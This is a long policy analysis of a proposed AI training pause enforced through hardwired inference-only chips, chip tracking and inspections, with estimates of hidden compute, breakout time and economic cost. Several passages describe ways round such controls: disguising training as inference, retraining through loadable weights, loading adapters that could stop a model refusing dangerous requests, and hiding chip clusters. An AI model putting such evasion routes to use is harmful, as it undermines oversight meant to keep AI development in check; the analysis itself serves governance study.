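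The HC1 also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, the two steps in chipmaking that mostly serve AI. Governments could therefore close those production lines and still let TSMC make hardwired chips. An inspector who found stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to a processor would know at once that the chip was not an HC1. This makes Krueger's halt considerably easier to check than if permitted and forbidden chips looked alike.

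### From 8 billion weights to a trillion

Llama 3.1 8B is far from the frontier. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would need

1,000 billion ÷ 8 billion = 125 chips

A trillion-weight model at the HC1's density would need 125 chips, each holding a different part of the model and passing its results to the next. That would require 125 different chip designs, with a total of 250 custom metal layers. At 200 watts each, the chips would draw 25 kilowatts. Taalas plans to fit 20 billion weights on a chip in its next generation, which would cut the number of chips to 50. The true number is probably higher, because each chip also needs room for working memory for the conversations it is processing.

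Taalas has simulated DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, running across many chips. *Taalas HC1* reports about 12,000 tokens a second for each user, at 7.6 cents per million tokens, compared with about 0.75 cents for the small Llama. Dividing DeepSeek R1's weights by the number each chip can hold gives 84 chips at the HC1's density or 34 at the next generation's. The 8 billion figure comes from a working chip and the rest from plans and simulations. Bajic scheduled a frontier model on the new chips for this winter, which will be a much better test of whether a hardwired pause could preserve the AI services people use now.

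AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, thinks the technology has a future. It announced on 6 August that it would buy Taalas (AMD, 2026). A Korean news site reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November, two days before Krueger's article came out (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

The purchase doesn't bring the world much closer to Krueger's plan, however. AMD intends to combine Taalas' technology with its own Instinct GPUs in complete systems, so a buyer would get a very fast fixed model and, in the same rack, chips that can train a new one. Customers want both while models keep improving, so AMD has no commercial reason to sell the hardwired part alone unless governments give it one.

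Hardwiring also moves enforcement from the user to the factory. An owner can't change the model in an HC1, but a chipmaker with the weights of a forbidden model could print that model instead by changing the same two layers. Inspectors would have to compare the masks with the approved weights before production. They would also have to guard unfinished wafers that lack only their custom layers, since a thief with access to another factory might finish them with a different model.

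### Fixed architecture, loadable weights

*Exstill* (2026) proposes a less rigid chip. It fixes the architecture in silicon but loads the weights, so a new model with the same architecture requires "a training run rather than a new chip". The design is for small models that assist a frontier model, for example by drafting text or screening requests. Those models change every few months while their jobs stay the same, so their owners don't want to replace the hardware each time.

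The feature that makes this chip attractive to businesses also makes it a poor way to enforce a pause. A developer could train an unapproved model elsewhere, with the same number and size of layers as the approved one, and load it onto the chip. The chip would run the same sequence of multiplications and could not detect that the weights were different.

Loadable weights also allow a crude kind of training, even if the chip can only do forward passes. In the one-weight example, load w = 2.1 and the loss is (6.3 − 9)² = 7.29. Load w = 1.9 and it is (5.7 − 9)² = 10.89. Divide the difference by the distance between the two weights:

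(7.29 − 10.89) ÷ 0.2 = −18

This is the same gradient as before, but the chip never had to calculate a derivative. An ordinary computer next to it could do the subtraction and load the new weight. With billions of weights, the computer would nudge them all at random and average the results over many runs, which is so slow and noisy that anyone with GPUs would use those instead. Retraining on such a chip is therefore possible but very inefficient, whereas the built-in weights of an HC1 can't change at all.

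A more practical way to cheat would be to use the chips for the inference in reinforcement learning, where much of the computing goes into generating the model's practice attempts. A developer could have thousands of loadable chips generate the attempts, update the weights on a small number of hidden GPUs, and send the new weights back to the chips. The permitted chips would then do most of the computing for a forbidden training run.

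The chip could refuse any weights that lack a regulator's digital signature. That would close both routes as long as nobody breaks the signature check, but a limit on a general chip depends on a similar lock. Existing security features don't provide this lock by themselves. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes how Nvidia's H100 can keep weights encrypted and decrypt them only inside a protected area. This stops the chip's owner from copying a company's model. Regulators would instead need the chip to stop its owner from running unapproved models.

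### Locks on general chips

Nearly all AI chips in use today can train and run any model, and a lock could work on these chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes one of the more detailed designs. The chipmaker would spread perhaps a thousand small security blocks across each chip, and each block would need a fresh license to keep working. To get one, the block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The block then checks the signature using the matching public key, which is stored in its own mask ROM so that an attacker can't replace the key.

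Nobody can reuse an old license, because each answers one particular random number. Suppose a million chips with a thousand blocks each need two licenses per block per day. In five years they would use

10⁶ × 10³ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

numbers, out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible ones. The chance that a block repeats a number the authority has already signed is practically zero. An attacker would do better to steal the secret key or to find a way around the blocks.

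A license of this kind lets the chip do any work, whether that is running a chatbot or training a model. A regulator could issue licenses only to data centers that accept inspections, but the inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing.

Throttling is meant to be more selective. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* aims for a chip that normally runs AI at full speed and slows down only when necessary. It rejects switching off a whole chip as too drastic, since that would also stop other work on the same system. To enforce a pause, the chip would have to slow down whenever it was used for training, and a developer could try to disguise training as inference. The paper also cites surveys that found most such enforcement mechanisms were policy proposals that engineers couldn't yet build.

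Inspectors might instead check the work from outside the chip. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored compute only runs permitted models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a version for governments that don't trust each other. Taps on the network cables would record what goes in and out of the chips, and the operator would commit to a record of the work that it couldn't change later. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of the work on isolated computers and compare the results.

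Sampling can catch a cheat with surprisingly little work. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are false and inspectors rerun 500, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent

This works only for recorded jobs, so the inspectors also need to be sure that the chips ran nothing else. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in his summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification would let operators turn them back on. Lui supports the research but warns against putting most technical and political hopes on inference-only methods.

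| Design | What enforces the limit | What a new model needs | Retraining on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the metal (Taalas HC1) | The wiring | New chips, in about two months | Impossible for the built-in weights |
| Fixed architecture (*Exstill*) | The fixed sequence of calculations | A file of weights with the same architecture | Very slow, through repeated forward passes |
| General chip with an off-switch, throttle or monitor | Licenses, keys and inspectors | A file of weights | Full speed, if the lock fails |

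The designs differ most when security fails. Someone who defeats the lock on a general chip can use it to train models, but a stolen HC1 can only run Llama 3.1 8B, though it does so quickly. Krueger's promise about stolen and smuggled chips is therefore credible only for hardwired chips. Locks and monitors are much more practical, however, because monitors at least could be added to existing data centers, while hardwired chips for frontier models would first have to be designed and made.

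### Could a fixed model still advance the frontier?

Krueger writes that inference-only chips "cannot be used to advance the frontier of AI capabilities". He is right about the metal version in one respect, since it can't be used to train a new model. But a fixed model can still become more capable in use, and it can help people build a better one.

Even the HC1 isn't completely fixed. It supports low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that its owner can load into rewritable memory on the chip. An adapter leaves the original W alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

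W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has only 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many. An adapter that small can teach a model a specialty or a new style, and it might also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Someone would normally train the adapter on other hardware, which is easy for a model as small and widely available as Llama 3.1 8B. If the model's weights were secret, an owner could still find an adapter by making small changes to its values and watching the results, as in the one-weight example, because the HC1 does forward passes extremely fast.

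An adapter is unlikely to turn a weak model into a frontier model. But if the approved model were already at the frontier, an adapter that improved it at one task, such as finding software flaws, would advance the frontier for that task. Regulators could close this gap by having the maker leave out support for adapters or accept only signed ones.

A model can be given more time to think without new weights. Suppose it solves a certain kind of programming problem in 5 percent of attempts, and an automatic test shows which attempts worked. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The extra reasoning is much faster on the HC1, which generates a million tokens in about a minute, whereas an H200 serving one user at 230 tokens a second would need 72 minutes. A pause that replaced today's GPUs with much faster fixed chips could therefore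 leave people with more capable AI systems than before, built from the same models.

The model's answers can also become training data for another model. At 17,000 tokens a second, one card produces about 1.5 billion tokens a day, roughly as much text as 10,000 long books. A model trained only to copy another will seldom surpass it, but it can do better if developers train it only on answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. Developers would still need chips that can train models, so the danger depends on how many old training chips remain in private hands.

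AI-assisted research is harder to block because it also uses inference. Partly for this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on inference among the powers that authorities may need. Hardwired chips would still make this research less productive, because most ideas for better training methods have to be tested in a training run. Researchers without training chips could test few of their promising ideas, but the rest would remain available for use when the pause ended or if someone got hold of a hidden cluster.

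So the claim is too strong as Krueger states it. Owners of hardwired chips couldn't use them to train new models, and that training drives much of AI progress. Some progress would continue through adapters, longer reasoning and new algorithms, though adapters are fairly easy to prevent.

How much that remaining progress matters depends on what causes the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI agreements, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with each gain in capability. "State hazard" comes from using a model of a given capability, and it adds up month by month. A hardwired pause would remove most of the step hazard but leave the state hazard. If the models of late 2026 can already cause a catastrophe, building them into millions of cheap, fast chips could increase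 the state hazard.

The same work helps show what hardwiring adds to a promise not to train. It assumes that a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers, all on the same chips. A lab that agreed to stop capability research could therefore break its word overnight by switching general chips from customers back to research. Rival labs with hardwired chips could not do this, and each would know that the other needed months to obtain new hardware before it could race again.

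However, hardwiring would hinder some safety research, which *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes can continue during a pause. Researchers could still study a model on a fixed chip by asking it questions, but they couldn't retrain it to be more honest, and they could look inside it only if the chip let them read the model's intermediate values. For work that fixed chips don't allow, they would need a closely supervised reserve of general chips, which a government might also use to cheat.

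### Who approves a model, and what if it has a flaw?

The hardest decision for whoever approves the models is how capable to let them be. If the approver accepts the leading models of late 2026, people keep the tools they have, including anyone who wants help with AI research or with breaking into computers. Allowing only weaker models would be safer, but the public would lose some of what it uses now. Krueger's plan would be easier to win support for if it allowed the leading models, but his fear of losing control of AI is a reason to allow only weaker ones.

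In an international pause, the United States and China would also have to agree on the list of approved models, or at least accept each other's choices. Either might suspect the other of approving a model with a hidden weakness or capability. A company with a model on the list would have a protected market during the pause, since no rival could release a better one. Listed companies would therefore have a reason to support the pause, while everyone else would have a reason to dispute the list.

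Approvers will make mistakes, and a mistake in metal is slow to undo. Suppose users discover that a particular phrase makes an approved model explain how to build a weapon. On a GPU, its developer can retrain the model and replace the weights everywhere within days. On hardwired chips there are several partial remedies:

- The operator can change the instructions the model receives, or screen its inputs and outputs with separate software. This is quick, and it is useless against someone who has stolen the chips and runs them without the screen.
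- The developer can issue an adapter that corrects the behavior. The chips then need adapter memory, which is also what an attacker would use to make the behavior worse, so everything depends on the signature check.
- The factory can make new chips with a corrected model. Taalas' two months would be the minimum, because data centers would also have to install them, and somebody would have to pay for the replacements.

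Developers may be able to afford a corrected chip design. Paresh Kharya, a Taalas executive, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as customizing the chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, customizing chips again for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $10 million. But a corrected model also needs corrected weights, so a developer would have to train during the pause. The rules would need an exception for repairs, and a developer could use a repair to make the model more capable.

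Regulators could also build off-switches into the hardwired chips, so that a flawed model would stop working when its licenses ran out, even on stolen chips. This would fix the worst problem with a permanent error, but whoever held the secret key for signing licenses could shut down other countries' AI. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept each other's control of the key. If every license needed both governments' signatures, either could switch off the chips everywhere by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, neither could withdraw a dangerous model without the other's consent.

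## Could existing chips be found and secret production prevented?

Governments could probably find most of the world's AI chips within weeks of an agreement, and nobody today could build a secret factory for leading chips. Finding 99.9 percent would be much harder, and the remaining 0.1 percent could still be enough to train a large model. Governments also can't get close to 99.9 percent without China, which has about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

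### What counts as finding a chip

Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. He uses this estimate to answer the common objection that adversaries would secretly continue developing AI during a pause. To continue in secret, he argues, a government would have to hide a large number of existing chips or covertly make new ones.

Locating a chip can mean knowing who bought it or knowing which building it is in. Governing it means being able to stop its owner from training with it. *How to Catch a GPU* shows how far apart these standards are, using Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million chips, roughly the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025:

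| Standard | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have identified the building | about 3 million | 15% |
| Researchers have identified the owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Researchers could probably identify the owner | about 19 million | 95% |
| Krueger's claim | more than 20.18 million | 99.9% |

A government could find more than the 15 percent. Epoch AI catalogs only large sites, which it confirms through permits, company documents and satellite images. A government could also order owners to report their chips, demand sales records and send inspectors. Those powers would quickly close most of the gap between 15 and 95 percent. By the paper's estimate, on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for, about 50 times as many as by Krueger's.

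A government that wants to know it has found 99.9 percent of chips also needs a total that is accurate to within 0.1 percent. Public totals are much rougher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of the world's capacity, but the rest could still be far more than one chip in a thousand. The chipmakers' own production records would be much better, but Nvidia, TSMC and Huawei would have to hand them over.

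### Smuggled and stored chips

Smuggling is the clearest reason to doubt the figure. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which is over 2 percent of the 20.2 million. Scher and colleagues put the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s in their 2025 draft agreement, a tenfold range that shows how uncertain the amount of smuggling is.

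Many smuggled chips probably run in Chinese data centers, where the Chinese authorities could find them if they wanted to. American officials would have a much harder time, because the sales records end with a middleman.

Some chips aren't in data centers. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile equals about 3 percent of the 2025 total. Chips in storage draw no power and give off no heat, so they lack the usual signs of a data center. Reuters still found out about them, which suggests that informants and shipping records can reveal stockpiles that satellites can't detect.

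Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where exported chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they could do so through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

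Even if Foster is right, the bill would help more with future chips than with those already sold. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It applies to chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, but most of the world's chips are in the United States. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill refers to "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on short notice.

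### What the missing 0.1 percent could do

Of 20 million H100-class chips, 0.1 percent is 20,000. Suppose each can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40 percent of that:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The stock has grown since the end of 2025, and at Li's growth rate of 2.6-fold a year it would reach 52 million chips by the end of 2026. 0.1 percent of roughly 50 million is 50,000 chips, which would take 58 days to perform 10^26 operations.

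The table compares these two hidden stocks with the million chips that *How to Catch a GPU* leaves unaccounted for.

| Operations in the training run | 20,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement) | 35 hours | 14 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ (limit in the Sanders-Casar bill) | 14 days | 6 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 145 days | 58 days | 3 days |
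| 10²⁷ | 4 years | 19 months | 29 days |

Developers publish little about the compute behind their best models, so it is uncertain how this compares with the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The 50,000 hidden chips could repeat that training in under two days. *The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, and 50,000 is about midway between those figures.

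But the leading developers have much more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had a little under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If one of them used 500,000 chips to train a single model for 100 days, the owner of the hidden chips would need 1,000 days to match it, plus compute for the experiments that come before a big run. So someone with the hidden 0.1 percent could probably train a strong model within months but would struggle to overtake the leaders quickly. During a pause, though, the leaders would have stopped advancing, and a slow competitor could eventually pass them.

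All of this assumes that one owner holds the missing chips and can link them together. If 99.9 percent of chips were found, the 50,000 still missing would be no worry if 50,000 people had one each, but they would give a single government a serious secret AI program. The stock is also growing, so the same 0.1 percent would be two and a half times as many chips a year later. A limit on the number of hidden chips any one party could hold would be a better test of the plan than a percentage.

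### From registration to halted production

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three jobs: finding existing chips, bringing every new chip under control, and making sure controlled chips aren't used to break the rules. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets out procedures for all three. It would let owners keep using general AI chips under supervision, while Krueger would replace those chips with inference-only ones. But his plan would still require finding the existing chips first and supervising them in much the same way until they were replaced.

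The draft would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists locations, chip types, serial numbers where available and network links, and the country updates it at least every 90 days.
2. Owners keep their chips but house them in declared sites that inspectors can visit. Large data centers stay where they are, and small clusters move into shared facilities. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.
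3. Inspectors track new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they reach a declared site.
4. Any factory whose output inspectors can't track stops making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them.
5. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic check what the chips are doing. If that isn't enough to rule out forbidden training, the operator switches the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

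The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The register starts at sixteen H100s because that many would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

Under a timetable in an appendix, inspectors would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take until the second year. This conflicts with the agreement itself, which allows 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix's timetable is more plausible. The delay would matter less than it seems, because most chips are in a few very large sites.

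Small data centers are the hardest to find. Satellites can reliably spot those that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Below that size, data centers look increasingly like other commercial buildings. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the paper concludes that outsiders can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively hiding it.

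Krueger's 0.1 percent, about 50,000 chips, falls within that range. One hidden site with 100,000 chips would hold 0.2 percent of the world's total and disprove his claim. Public evidence can't establish the 99.9 percent figure, at least against a government determined to hide chips. The figure is more believable for chips held by companies and universities, which leave sales records and have employees who talk.

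Technology for checking what a chip is doing is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. Meters built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Power data are available now, but without other evidence they can't show whether chips are training AI or running a climate simulation. Krueger's plan has the advantage that hardwired chips wouldn't need such meters. Until those chips replaced the old ones, governments would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and power shutoffs.

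Rival governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections at former missile production sites for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a factory and X-ray some of them. Chips are much easier to smuggle out of a building than missiles, but a useful AI cluster needs thousands of chips.

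### Could anyone make chips in secret?

Krueger's argument about secret factories is stronger. *The Closing Window* ranks chipmaking among the most complex industrial processes ever developed. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps only two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that such a plant is too large and complex to keep secret today, and probably will be for several years. If dangerous AI came to need much less compute, a smaller and simpler plant might be enough. But it would still be larger and easier to find than a data center with the same number of chips, so the data center would remain the bigger problem.

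A known factory could also make more chips than it declares. This risk is greater under Krueger's plan than under a complete shutdown, because factories would stay open to make inference-only chips. Inspectors would have to account for what enters and leaves them. They could also check the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which most training chips need but a chip like Taalas' HC1 doesn't.

China would need to hide its factories only if it joined the agreement. Huawei already sells its own AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, supplied a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after TSMC began mass-producing chips at that level. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it passes each wafer through older machines several times, which costs more and tends to yield fewer working chips.

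Chinese factories now make an uncertain number of AI chips, but even a small share of the world total could matter. If sales have kept growing at the rate Josh You estimates, chipmakers worldwide now sell about 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter. A 1 percent Chinese share would be 100,000 a quarter, twice the hidden stock in Krueger's figure.

Chinese chip designers still depend partly on Taiwan. In November 2026 TSMC reportedly paused shipments to some of them after new US rules required designers to prove that their chips comply with export controls (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The rules cover even 16- and 14-nanometer technology, which is a decade old. The United States can restrict China's chip supply without its consent. But each restriction gives China another reason to build its own industry, and its reluctance to accept the H200s in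 Hong Kong suggests that it already wants to.

### How much warning would others get?

Breakout time is how long a country would need, after it starts breaking an agreement or leaves it, to get what the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal with Iran was meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Other governments get less than the full breakout time to respond, because they first have to notice:

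warning = breakout time − detection time

Suppose a government secretly trains a dangerous model on 50,000 hidden chips, and foreign intelligence agencies need six months to find out. If training takes 10^26 operations, it finishes in 58 days, before the agencies detect it. If it takes 10^27, it lasts 19 months, which leaves other governments 13 months to act. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI needs, so negotiators couldn't set a breakout time for AI as confidently as they can for a nuclear bomb, where physicists know roughly how much uranium is required.

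A country could also leave the agreement openly. Under the draft, it would still have its general AI chips unless other governments managed to disable them. China's 10 percent of the world's compute would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, which could in theory perform 10^27 operations in six days. The United States, with 72 percent according to Bogaart and colleagues, would need less than a day. Linking that many chips would take far longer than the calculation, but the breakout would still be quick. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, but they chose to keep the benefits of existing AI and rely on enforcement.

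Krueger's plan does better here once the old chips have been replaced. A country that left the agreement with only hardwired chips would have to make training chips before it could start a large training run. The factories to make them would still exist. In late 2025 chipmakers were selling about 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter, or 100,000 about every two days. Most of the warning would therefore come from the time needed to change over the production lines, process the first wafers and install the chips. That would probably take months for a country with access to TSMC and longer for China, whose factories are less advanced.

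### Why the search gets harder with time

*The Closing Window* describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, several of which would make Krueger's search for chips harder. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and governments that expect a pause might stockpile them before it starts. The paper recommends that governments require location tracking on new chips and encourage small buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips.

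Better algorithms would make small hidden clusters more dangerous. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 50,000 chips for 58 days today. At the slow end of that range, 10,000 chips could do the same job in the same time after about a year and a half, because

3^1.46 ≈ 5

At the fast end, it would take less than five months. A cluster of 10,000 is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The 99.9 percent figure could remain accurate throughout while providing less and less protection.

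Halting chip production would not stop this, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check that countries obey such a rule, including several for finding secret projects. Scher and colleagues think interviews could help, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Interviews would be less useful against a government whose AI models do much of the research.

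Distributed training would also weaken the search. Each of several sites trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only now and then, whereas the chips in a single cluster exchange results after every step. The sites can therefore be far apart and use much slower connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should track chips rather than data centers, because a state that couldn't hide one large site might be able to hide several smaller ones. Krueger's focus on chips fits that advice.

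According to *The Closing Window*, the spread of chips is difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress is almost impossible to. The paper finds no clear point of no return and concludes that governments should act early. It comes from MIRI, which also wrote the draft agreement and wants AI development to stop. The paper's reasoning supports tracking chips now, even for people who oppose a pause, because tracking costs relatively little and keeps the option of a pause open. That reasoning doesn't by itself show that a pause should start now.

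### Without trust, but not without consent

Krueger promises a pause "without trusting China", and some of the work needs no cooperation from Beijing. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a LessWrong explainer, distinguishes verification that one country can do alone from verification that requires both to cooperate. The United States can photograph Chinese data centers from space and study Nvidia's sales records. With its allies, it can refuse to sell China advanced chips, memory and EUV machines.

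Foreign inspectors can't enter a Chinese data center, count the wafers at SMIC, or replace chips without China's consent. A pause that left China out would not cover its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, a hundred times the hidden stock that Krueger's figure allows. An American-led coalition could use sanctions to press China to consent, but that may fail.

So Krueger is right only in a narrow sense. If China agreed to inspections, the United States could check its conduct without trusting it, as it did with the Soviet Union. The draft agreement assumes the same low level of trust and encourages both countries to gather their own intelligence. But surprise inspections would need approval from a council that the two countries lead together and that acts only by consensus. As drafted, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites.

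*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement. Military sites would probably be the hardest to check, since either country may keep AI chips there and neither will want to show them to the other. China would also have more to check, because the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. Chinese inspectors would therefore need regular access to the data centers of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and the US government would have to allow it.

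## What would a chip-based pause cost, and could it do harm?

A chip-based pause would let people keep the AI they have but would end the growth that investors are paying for. Krueger promises that it can work without "tanking the U.S. economy". His promise is believable for the chatbots and coding tools people use today, but much less so for the stock market and the companies that build data centers. A sudden halt could help cause a recession.

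### What would continue and what would stop

| Activity | During the pause | Who would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models | Continues, if the leading models are on the approved list | The public, businesses, AI companies |
| Selling chips that can train | Stops | Nvidia and AMD, TSMC, the memory makers |
| Selling inference-only chips | Starts, once somebody can make them for large models | TSMC, and AMD through Taalas |
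| Building data centers | Slows sharply | Cloud companies, landlords, lenders, builders |
| Training better models | Stops | AI researchers and everyone who would have used the models |

Much of today's AI computing is in the first row. Normal Computing, which develops inference chips, cites the consulting firm Deloitte's figures, in which inference made up a third of AI compute in 2023 and half in 2025, and is projected to make up two thirds in 2026.

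The investment at stake includes more than $3 trillion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to data centers, leases and energy (Stanciuc, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, 2026). A Chinese report on the same count, 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), divides it into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier.

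A pause would destroy less than the full $3 trillion. Some of that money is for other things, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licenses for Alphabet and Amazon, and some falls due over decades. Many of the buildings could also house inference-only chips instead.

Annual spending is a better guide to the immediate shock. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts expected spending for 2026 at $745 billion, about 2.5 percent of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. But a good part of that buys hardware from abroad, and imports don't count toward US output. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) therefore concludes that the boom adds less to American growth than the headline figures suggest.

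Suppose a chip halt cut the $745 billion in half, and half of the lost spending would have gone on imports:

$745 billion × ½ × ½ ≈ $186 billion, or 0.6 percent of US output

That would hurt, but US output fell by about 4 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. However, other investment has been weak. Private fixed investment grew at annual rates of 7.1, 4.4 and 1 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues find that information technology contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points to that growth, so all other investment combined shrank slightly in each quarter. Their category includes ordinary software as well as AI, so these figures overstate what a pause would remove.

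They estimate that the services new data centers sell could soon add about as much to US output as the investment in them has. This supports Krueger's argument because a pause would let finished data centers keep selling those services.

### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders, including anyone with a retirement fund, would lose money first. Suppose 40 percent of the stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. If a pause halved that part, the whole market would fall by 20 percent. People spend less when they feel poorer, so the fall could damage the economy more than the lost construction would.

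Stock prices may be sensitive to limits on AI. Technology stocks had their steepest fall since the pandemic in the week of the midterms, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: The Blue Wave & AI Data Centers*. The crash wiped out about $3 trillion, and President Trump blamed the election. The newly elected governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have more than 40 percent of planned US data center capacity, had promised to pause or slow construction.

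MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) dispute his explanation in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. They point out that AI stocks were falling before the vote because investors doubted that revenue would ever match the spending. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

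If Trump is right that a few governors' promises caused a crash, a worldwide halt to chip production would probably cause a much bigger one. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, part of the loss that people would blame on a pause is coming anyway, and stopping early could keep companies from wasting money. They expect slower construction to push developers toward useful applications. But they are writing about building fewer data centers, whereas a pause would stop models from improving and so remove much of the revenue investors still hope for.

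Long leases would spread the damage beyond the chip industry. Nearly half of Meta's more than $800 billion in commitments is for data center leases that haven't started, some of them for 30 years. Meta would owe the rent whether or not it could fill the buildings. It could afford this better than Oracle, which doesn't expect positive free cash flow (cash left after investment) until 2028 and plans to rely partly on credit from suppliers and advance payments from customers. Among other countries, Taiwan and South Korea would lose the most relative to their size.

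### Would buyouts or new chips make up for it?

Governments could compensate the owners of old chips, as Krueger proposed in April. An H100 cost about $31,000 as part of a small cluster in 2025. Newer chips do the same work for less, so take $20,000 for each H100-equivalent and a stock of 50 million:

50 million × $20,000 = $1 trillion

About $720 billion of that would be for chips in the United States. A buyout would move the loss from shareholders to taxpayers, many of whom dislike the companies they would be paying. It would also cover only the chips. Nvidia's expected future sales are worth far more to its shareholders, and no government is likely to pay for them.

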